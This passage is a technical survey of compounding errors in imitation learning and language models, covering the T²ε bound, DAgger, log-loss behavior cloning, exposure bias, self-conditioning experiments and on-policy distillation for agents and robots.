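*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) illustrates the problem with a racing game. A person drives some laps while the computer records each screen image and the steering angle. A linear model then learns to predict the angle from the image. It does almost as well on held-out images as on the training images, but when it steers, the car soon leaves the road.

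A model trained on recordings of a person's driving will at some point steer a little differently from the person, and the car will drift away from the center of the lane. The next images show the road from a position that was rare in the recordings, so the model is more likely to steer badly again, which takes the car further from the positions it was trained on. Testing the model on held-out images would not reveal this problem, because those images also came from the person's driving.

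The model failed three or four times per lap, and still failed several times however much data Bagnell's group gave it. A good driver is seldom near the edge of the road, so extra laps add few examples of how to steer back from it.

### Deriving the T²ε bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much these errors can cost. Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the chance that it picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps of the expert's runs. If J is the expected total cost, π the learned policy and π* the expert, then

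J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The proof is short for an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. It compares the policy and the expert when both start in the same state and the environment uses the same random draws for both throughout.

1. Until the policy first picks a different action, the two runs are identical. The first disagreement therefore happens in a state that the expert also visits.
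2. The chance of a disagreement on the expert's states averages ε per step, so the chance of at least one in T steps is at most Tε.
3. Without a disagreement, both runs cost the same. With one, the policy's run can cost at most 1 more on each step, or T in total.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of any disagreement is at most 0.1 and the bound is 10. If each error affected only its own step, the expected cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

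The proof assumes nothing about what the policy does after its first error, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which the policy never recovers and pays the full cost until the end. The cost reaches 10 only if, in addition, all the errors happen at the first step. The policy would then have a 10% chance of getting that step wrong and would never be the first to go wrong later. The table shows how much depends on recovery, with a cost of 1 for each step off course:

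| After an error (ε = 0.001) | Extra cost, T = 100 | Extra cost, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Later steps are unaffected | 0.1 | 1 |
| 20% chance of recovering at each step | 0.48 | 5 |
| No recovery, errors equally likely at every step | 4.9 | 368 |
| No recovery, all errors at the first step | 10 | 1,000 |

If the policy has a steady chance of recovering from a mistake, its total error grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. If it can't recover, the total error grows roughly like T² until the policy spends most of its time off course.

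Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each element of a sequence from the previous one. Suppose a model has to write alternating 0s and 1s and looks only at the last symbol. After one slip, every later symbol is wrong until it slips again. With an error rate of ε, the expected number of wrong symbols is

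T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2,

which is 4.7 for ε = 0.001 and T = 100. The model is still right 99.9% of the time about which symbol should follow the last one.

A policy can recover from a mistake only if the task allows it and the policy has learned how. Ross and colleagues measure how well the task allows recovery with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. On a wide road u is small because the expert can steer back within a few steps, but beside a cliff it can be as large as the number of steps left. They prove that a policy with error rate ε *in the states it reaches itself* has an extra cost of at most uTε, which is 0.3 in the example if u = 3.

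Behavior cloning controls the error rate only in the expert's states, so a forgiving task isn't enough to guarantee the smaller bound. The DAgger algorithm has the expert label states that the learner reaches. Bagnell adds that T is best understood as how long one mistake can have effects, which may be much shorter than the whole task.

### Which problems more demonstrations can fix

Whether more demonstrations help depends on why the policy makes errors. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, distinguish three regimes:

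| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every state the learner reaches? | What prevents compounding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Enough demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Expert answers in the learner's own states |

More demonstrations can fully solve the problem only in the easy regime, where ε can fall to zero and a policy that never disagrees with the expert stays in the states the expert visits. In the other regimes, some error remains even with unlimited data because the policy is too simple or lacks information that the expert had.

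In the Goldilocks regime, the recordings contain examples of recovery. Suppose no state is more than C times as common in the learner's runs as in the expert's. A learner with an error rate of ε on the expert's states then has an error rate of at most Cε on its own, and its extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. In the running example with u = 1, the bound falls from 10 to 0.5 if C is 5, but stays at 10 if C is 100 or more.

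Spencer and colleagues propose removing the factor C with a family of methods called ALICE. One version runs the learner in a simulator and estimates how much more often it visits each state than the expert does. It then gives the recorded examples more weight where that ratio is high, and retrains. A policy that can't be right everywhere then makes fewer errors in the states it visits. This doesn't work in the hard regime, because there are no examples to reweight in states the expert never visited.

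The regimes describe a learner and a task together, so a more capable network can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which others had reported poor results for behavior cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different networks. They also cloned experts on seven standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations each. On Walker2d, a simulated walking task, the clone scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496. The largest shortfall was on a four-legged walker, where the clone scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186, but both scores varied widely between runs. They conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to show compounding errors, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a method prevents such errors.

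### Avoiding the horizon penalty with log loss

Even in the easy regime, a task twice as long might need four times as many demonstrations, because the bound is T²ε and, in older analyses, ε falls in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that behavior cloning can avoid this fourfold increase if it minimizes log loss, the usual loss for language models.

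Suppose the learner chooses from |Π| policies, one of which is the expert's, and the total reward of a run is between 0 and R. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The bound on the shortfall doesn't depend on the number of steps. With a million candidate policies, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 0.14 whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

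The log losses in a run sum to the negative log of the probability that the policy would take all of the expert's actions in that run. Minimizing this sum therefore fits the distribution of whole runs, which limits the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run. The older proof bounded this chance only by Tε. The chance is the same in the learner's runs as in the expert's, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement. Foster and colleagues can therefore move from the expert's states to the learner's without an extra factor of T.

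The result has several conditions. The set of candidate policies must include the expert's. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, since otherwise there is more to learn as T grows. And the total reward must stay bounded. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T. For deterministic experts, these conditions combine as follows:

| | Total reward bounded | Each step earns up to 1 |
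|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every step | No growth with T | Grows like T |
| Separate parameters for each step | Grows like T | Grows like T² |

The expert must also be deterministic for the shortfall to shrink like 1/n. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall may shrink only like 1/√n. In that case, when each step can earn up to 1, the learner may need on the order of T² demonstrations even with shared parameters. In the worst case, asking the expert questions during training doesn't help.

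Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with imitators that had the same architecture as their experts, so that the first condition held. On Walker2d and the Atari game Beamrider, with total reward kept on a fixed scale, the shortfall did not grow significantly with the length of a run. It did grow in a text task in which a transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences, judging by the size of its weights. That measure is only a rough proxy for complexity, but longer tasks are often harder to represent.

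### When no model in the class is right

No language model exactly represents the distribution of human text, so the first condition fails for next-token training. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* examines this case, called misspecification. It measures how much two distributions over whole sequences differ by their squared Hellinger distance. If the best available model is at distance d from the truth, next-token training can produce a model whose distance from the truth grows in proportion to T·d until it reaches a constant.

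Minimizing log loss can select the worse model. Suppose model A matches the true distribution except on one text in 10,000, where its loss is 1 nat per token too high. Its average excess loss is 0.0001 nats per token. Model B has an excess loss of 0.00009 nats per token on every text, so training selects B. But B's excess adds up to 0.09 nats over 1,000 tokens and 0.9 nats over 10,000. At that length, the distribution of texts B generates differs noticeably from that of real texts, while A still handles all but one text in 10,000 correctly.

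More data can't fix this, because B really does have the lower loss. The paper also proves that every objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can have an error factor that grows in proportion to T. A method that compares whole sequences can keep the factor constant, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do this even for a simple family of linear models. These worst-case results show that next-token training has no general guarantee against compounding errors, but they don't show that these errors are severe in actual language models.

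### Continuous actions

The log-loss argument has another gap in robotics. A steering angle is a real number, so a learned policy will almost always differ from the expert by a tiny amount. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is then 1, so a bound based on that chance is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learned policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a deviation that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. The result holds even in systems where the effects of disturbances die out both with and without the expert's control. It applies to any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, provided the expert and the learned policy are both smooth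 and deterministic, though the learned policy may also add noise that doesn't depend on the state.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. A learner that imitates well on the expert's states therefore risks destabilizing its system, and small errors then grow exponentially.

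More complex policies can avoid this result. Robots often use action chunking, where the policy commits to several actions at once, or diffusion policies, which generate actions with randomness that can depend on the state. In simulations of a system built to be difficult, ordinary behavior cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. But over a long run, taking no action worked better than every learned policy, because the system settled down by itself.

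Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states also prevent the exponential growth, which gives robot developers a reason to record imperfect driving as well as perfect driving. If the system itself may be unstable, no method that uses only demonstrations can rule out exponential growth. But it doesn't always occur in practice. Foster and colleagues found no significant growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

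### Exposure bias in text generation

When a language model writes, each new token becomes part of the text that it continues. During next-token training, that text comes from the training data, but in use, more and more of it comes from the model. Researchers call the resulting problem exposure bias because training doesn't expose the model to its own mistakes.

A language model can correct a wrong sentence, but the sentence stays in its context, whereas a car that returns to the center of the road is in the same position as if it had never drifted. Developers now train most language models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own outputs and so gives it practice with its own errors. Researchers proposed such training as a remedy for exposure bias as early as 2015.

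Long outputs can fail even without exposure bias. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, it completes t steps with probability p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the length at which the model succeeds half the time is then about ln(0.5)/ln(p). This is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999, so a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks. With exposure bias, p should also fall after the model makes errors.

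### Injecting errors into a model's history

Sinha and colleagues tested this prediction with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

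All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered without reasoning first. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. This could be because the context was longer or contained errors.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's early mistakes cause later ones by replacing its past answers with artificial ones and choosing the share that were wrong. This makes the data interventional about the effect of past errors. Comparing conversations with many and few errors wouldn't isolate that effect, since a difficult dictionary could cause both early and late mistakes.

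Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Greater size largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they still did worse when the history contained errors.

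A likely reason is that next-token training rewards a model for continuing a text in the same manner. In a document a person wrote, many wrong sums are good evidence that the next sum will be wrong. Sinha and colleagues link the effect to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, which is useful when the examples are correct.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or that removing earlier reasoning from the context had made each turn more independent. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

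### Does the effect persist in newer models?

Experiments from 2026 show that reasoning doesn't always prevent the effect. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing a new one. These are average accuracies over four sets of competition mathematics problems, 60 problems in all:

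| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

The drop was small for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 and large for the open-weight models. Qwen3-32B lost about 16 points, although reasoning had protected Qwen3 models in the running-total task. In that task, a model can ignore a wrong total from an earlier turn because it doesn't help with looking up the next word, whereas here a model can follow the method in a wrong solution to the same problem. In a number puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions, the models' attempts were more like the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they hadn't. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't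 restore their accuracy on most tasks.

Other models wrote many of those drafts, so the table measures the effect of errors in the context regardless of which model made them. Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers. Its accuracy fell from round to round, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts improved with more attempts.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in some commercial models. They put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. Where possible, they used the model's most common mistake on that problem. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on coding problems. The sets were small (43 and 50 problems), and the coding set contained only problems the model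 had failed on its first try, so these figures probably overstate the effect on typical work. In smaller open models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

A model's earlier answer can also affect its answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) places a "yes" or "no" in the model's previous turn and measures how much this shifts the odds of "yes" on the next question. In small models, ten attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) accounted for the whole effect. In models with 70–72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for only 28–40% of it, so disabling a few heads is unlikely to remove the effect from large models.

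Models often recover from errors, unlike in the worst case behind the T²ε bound. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts an error into reasoning that had led to a correct answer and makes the model continue from there. The model carried the error through to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, or 43.0% by a simpler count. In the rest it reached the right answer, either by explicitly correcting the error or, more often, by continuing as if the error weren't there.

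The evidence for the newest models is less direct. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that simulates a 3D world. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. Fable 5.1's score declined about as much in Claude Code, a program that lets it act as an agent, and GPT-6 Astra's declined least in a similar program, Codex CLI. But a constant chance of failure at each step would also produce a decline, and the benchmark doesn't vary the errors in the context, so it can't show whether these models self-condition. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, notes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines with length, and that a model's reliability is hard to separate from that of the software around it.

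Training can reduce the effect. Nam and colleagues trained small open models by reinforcement learning on conversations that already contained mistakes, rewarding them for still reaching the right answer. When the context contained errors, these models did 43–60% better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned models to start over after judging a draft wrong. This also helped, but accuracy remained lower than it was without a draft.

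## Training on the learner's own states with expert corrections

A policy trained on an expert's runs has few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. One remedy is to let the learner act, see where it ends up, and ask the expert what to do there. The standard algorithm for this is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recording.
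2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of these states with the right action.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on validation runs.

The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, with a probability that falls each round. This keeps the dataset from filling up with states reached through mistakes that early policies make but later ones won't.

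### What DAgger guarantees

The extra cost of behavior cloning can reach T²ε, which is 10 for ε = 0.001 and T = 100. DAgger's guarantee depends instead on u, the most that recovering from one wrong action can cost the expert. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all rounds. Further rounds shrink the constant. If the penalty for recovering from a mistake is at most 5, the main term is 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5.

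The first part of the proof compares runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. The expert takes every action when t = 0, and the learner does when t = 100. Raising t by one gives the learner one more action, in a state it reached by its own actions. This adds cost only if the learner and the expert disagree in that state, and then it adds at most u. Summed over all steps, the added cost is at most uTε.

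The second part shows that DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate on its own states. Each policy trains on the states from earlier rounds and then produces new ones. Any states where it makes mistakes enter the dataset with the right labels. Ross and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss, which makes successive policies differ less and less. The policies' average error on their own states then approaches that of the best single policy on the pooled data, and at least one policy does as well as the average.

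The improvement from 10 to 0.5 assumes that ε stays at 0.001. But a single policy now has to act correctly both in the expert's usual states and in the unusual states the learner reaches. If the best policy's error rate on this harder mixture is 0.01, the main term rises to 5. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which deep neural networks don't have, so for them it gives a reason to expect improvement but doesn't guarantee it.

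Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, where cloning failed as in Bagnell's example. In each round, they collected one lap of data, about 1,000 images. With DAgger's policy, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never did after 15. With an earlier algorithm by Ross and Bagnell, which chooses at random among several policies, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

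In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because no demonstration showed how to get away. With DAgger, the character covered about 3,000 units of stages roughly 4,250 units long. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the policy reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess to help predict the next letter. Accuracy was 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, so errors have little chance to compound.

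### In what sense the data are interventional

In ordinary demonstrations, the expert's earlier choices lead to each state, so anything the expert knew can affect both the state and the next action. When the learner acts, the learner's choices lead to the state, and the expert only responds. DAgger therefore collects interventional data on how the expert responds to a situation.

Suppose a driver pulls over for an ambulance, and the recording has no sound. In the demonstrations, a car at the curb is a sign of an ambulance, and the driver keeps the brake on. If the learner pulled over by mistake, the expert's label is to drive on. DAgger pools these labels with the original demonstrations, so a policy that can't hear the siren will learn some average of the two. (Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching also has an expert respond to what the learner did, and researchers can use expert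 queries to find out which inputs cause the expert's actions.)

Letting the learner act is an intervention in the broad sense because it replaces the expert's rule for choosing actions with a new one, even though it doesn't fix the state at a chosen value. The expert's labels contain no information about what the expert's action would have led to, because the environment responded to the learner's action.

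If the expert takes over, the record includes what happened next, though the timing of the takeover depends on the situation. The longer the expert stays in control, the more the states resemble those in ordinary demonstrations.

### Human takeovers of robots

People find it awkward to label steering angles for a car that doesn't respond, so roboticists often prefer to let the person take over. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence combined takeovers with reinforcement learning. Their robot model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

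The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert operator takes over to correct mistakes. A second network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action counts as good if it led to more progress than this network predicted, and every human correction counts as good. The robot model trains on all the data with an extra input that marks each action as good or bad. When the robot is in use, this input is set to "good".

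The baseline was the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations of each task. Collecting data on the robot more than doubled the number of successes per hour for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, and it roughly halved the failure rate. Three experiments show how much of this needed takeovers:

| Task | Attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, no takeovers | 50% more successes per hour |
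| Assembling boxes | 600 alone, 360 with takeovers | Twice as many successes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 600, no takeovers | 97% success |

The robot therefore improved a lot on two of the tasks without any corrections. The box experiment used both kinds of data, so it can't show what the takeovers added. Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find solutions it wouldn't try by itself. They note that taking over is disruptive, and that even experts can't do it with consistent quality or use it to make the robot faster.

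Data from the robot's own states wasn't enough by itself, either. On the T-shirts and shorts, two other reinforcement learning methods trained on the same data improved little, if at all, on the baseline.

Takeovers can also supplement a large set of demonstrations. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained a model to play 3D video games from more than 8,300 hours of human play. When the model got stuck, a person briefly took control, and only the person's actions counted in training. These corrections made up less than 1% of the annotated data.

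### On-policy distillation

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and a stronger model can serve as the expert. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher, ordinarily on answers the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token, which makes the method closely related to DAgger.

The judgement usually comes from the reverse KL divergence. If S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the next token v, then

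reverse KL = Σ_v S(v) · log[S(v)/T(v)],
forward KL = Σ_v T(v) · log[T(v)/S(v)].

Suppose the teacher gives two good tokens 49.5% each and a bad one 1%. One student gives the first good token 98% and the others 1% each. A second student gives each token a third. Forward KL is much lower for the second student (0.36 against 1.59), because that student gives substantial probability to everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL is lower for the first (0.63 against 0.91), because that student rarely writes what the teacher rarely would.

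Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, compares how much data and computation several training methods need to improve a model's score on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 60% after training on 400,000 teacher-written answers. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The lab extrapolated from the earlier progress to estimate that ordinary distillation would need about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach the same score.

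The post also cites the Qwen3 developers' results. From a starting score of 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. In distillation, the teacher gives feedback on every token instead of the single grade per answer used in reinforcement learning.

These comparisons show that on-policy distillation can be cheap, but they change several things at once. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, provide a useful way to separate them:

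| Method | Who produces the situation | Whose action the model trains on | Weight of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher | Teacher | Equal |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner | Learner | How much better than expected the result was |
| On-policy distillation | Learner | Learner | How much more likely the teacher finds it than the learner does |
| DAgger | Learner, or learner and teacher in turns | Teacher | Equal |

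Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in all three columns, so a comparison between them can't show which difference matters.

### Expert corrections for software agents

Compounding errors should matter more when a model takes dozens of steps. A software agent searches files, edits code and runs tests, and an early mistake can waste the rest of the run. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far the histories of a student trained by behavior cloning drifted from its expert's in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. The gap rose sharply between about the 10th and 30th turns and then kept growing slowly.

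Their remedy resembles a takeover at a random time. The student starts a task, and at a turn drawn from 0 to 30 the expert takes over and finishes it. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, removed runs with long repetitive loops, and trained the student on the expert's turns alone. The student had 32 billion parameters, and the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

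| Extra training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same, training on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| The same, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Corrected runs helped the student more than additional expert runs did. The fifth row is the most informative because its runs contain the same situations as the row with 40.0%. Training the student to repeat its own actions, even from successful runs, removed almost all of the gain, although a 7-billion-parameter student did equally well either way. Training on the right states therefore isn't enough if the actions to copy there are poor.

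Li and colleagues stayed closer to DAgger. At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher's share falls over training. The teacher labels every turn, whoever acts. They compared this with other methods on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified issues, using students with 4 and 8 billion parameters:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
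| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The reinforcement learning row isn't a fair comparison because that method trained on only 293 tasks, while the others drew on 2,338. DAgger-style mixing beat on-policy distillation by about 18 issues with the smaller student and 17 with the larger. Either gap alone could be partly due to chance, but the methods ranked in the same order at both sizes.

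On-policy distillation improved slowly at first because a weak student working alone soon reaches states from which it makes little useful progress. With about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student resolved 13% of a 100-issue subset after on-policy distillation and 20% after DAgger-style training. Supervised fine-tuning stalled later, peaking at 20% and then slipping to 19% with more data, while DAgger-style training rose to 26%.

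Li and colleagues also measured the reverse KL between student and teacher on texts the student produced. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126, even though the student was still training on the teacher's runs. With DAgger-style training, it stayed near 0.10. This is fairly direct evidence that DAgger-style training reduces the student's disagreement with the teacher in the student's own states.

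### When the student's own states don't help

On shorter tasks, who writes the training answers can matter little. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students with 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They separately varied who wrote the answers, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, and repeated each combination three times.

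The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written answers and 73% with teacher-written ones. Forward KL gave 71–73% in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and did better with student-written answers. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) theoretically links teacher-written answers to forward KL and student-written answers to reverse KL. Experimenters usually change both together, so they can easily mistake an effect of the divergence for an effect of which model wrote the answers.

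In the same experiment, Piskorz and colleagues found that performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and dropped by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, whoever wrote the answers. This casts doubt on the explanation, given in several earlier studies, that reinforcement learning seems to damage a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does because it trains on the model's own outputs. Student-written answers did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task, but this advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

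Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, asked whether the student's answers have to be fresh. They had the student write its answers once, before training, and reused them throughout. This beat standard on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 pairs of students and teachers. Here are three of the pairs, with average scores on competition mathematics:

| Student | Overlap with teacher | Before training | Fresh answers | Fixed answers |
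|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 9.0% | 26.2% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 18.3% | 44.9% | 57.4% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B | 89.3% | 67.1% | 74.1% | 74.1% |

"Overlap" is the share of the 64 likeliest next tokens that student and teacher have in common. Fixed answers helped most when it was low. (The 26.2% comes from another paper's run, so the 4B row is the safer comparison.)

Fixed answers from the student also beat fixed answers from the teacher on both pairs that Zhao and colleagues tested. So the student's states mattered, but continued interaction often made results worse. Their explanation is that a student's answers can get longer and stranger during training, until the teacher has little useful guidance to give. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) makes the related point that a teacher that can solve a problem from scratch may still be bad at continuing from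 someone else's mistaken reasoning. DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert's labels are good wherever the learner ends up, an assumption that can fail for language models.

### The tandem experiments

In 1963, the psychologists Held and Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only that animal developed normal vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapts this experiment to game-playing agents.

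An active agent learned by playing Atari games. A passive agent with the same architecture but different starting weights trained on the same data in the same order, and played only in tests. The passive agent did much worse in most games. After 100 million steps, the two agents disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average.

Both agents had interventional data, since the record contained the results of the active agent's actions, some of which it chose at random. The passive agent was like someone reading a published experiment, so a lack of interventional data can't explain its failure.

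The passive agent lacked a chance to test its own errors. Suppose moving right is worth 5 and moving left is worth 3, but an agent estimates left at 8. If the agent is in control, it will move left, do worse than expected and lower the estimate. A passive agent can correct the estimate only if the active agent moves left often enough. Otherwise the error remains, and the passive agent moves left whenever it gets to play.

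Several follow-up experiments support this account:

- When the active agent acted at random more often, the passive agent's relative performance improved. More training on the same data made it worse.
- Ostrovski and colleagues copied a well-trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's play. The copy soon got much worse in all but the easiest games, although it had started out identical.
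- Giving the passive agent the active agent's own training targets closed only a little of the gap.
- When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially. At 50% it disappeared.

The gap also shrank greatly, and closed in some games, when the passive network learned to copy the active network's estimates for every action. Detailed labels from a good teacher can therefore replace much of the experience an agent would otherwise need.

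Ostrovski and colleagues conjectured that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset. Later results are more encouraging when an agent collects its data in a few large batches. Amin and colleagues' robot trained on a fixed dataset between rounds of collection and still improved within two rounds. They restarted from the pretrained model each round, which they found helped avoid drift. Zhao and colleagues' student models succeeded after collecting only one batch. But all these models had extensive pretraining, and the students had a teacher's probability for every token, so their success doesn't show that a game-playing agent could learn from scratch this way.

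### Causal information or familiar states?

In the language experiments, the teacher's response depends on the same text that the student sees. No hidden cause affects both the text and the response, so observing a text and setting it give the same distribution of teacher actions. Training on the student's own runs therefore remedies covariate shift by changing which texts appear in training, but there is no confounding for it to correct. Li and colleagues' measurements and the success of fixed student answers both fit this explanation.

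Reinforcement learning adds causal information because it records what the learner's actions led to. This probably explains why Amin and colleagues' robot could improve without corrections and become faster. Demonstrations give the robot one way to fold a shirt, and its own attempts then show which of its movements waste time. But the tandem experiments show that such information is of limited use if it is mostly about actions the learner wouldn't choose.

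Human corrections of robots could help in both ways. An operator may hear or remember something the cameras miss. Corrections in the robot's own states would then also weaken a misleading correlation. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing corrections with demonstrations that start from the same states, while controlling what the operator can perceive, but none of the robot experiments above did this.

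### Expert time and unsafe states

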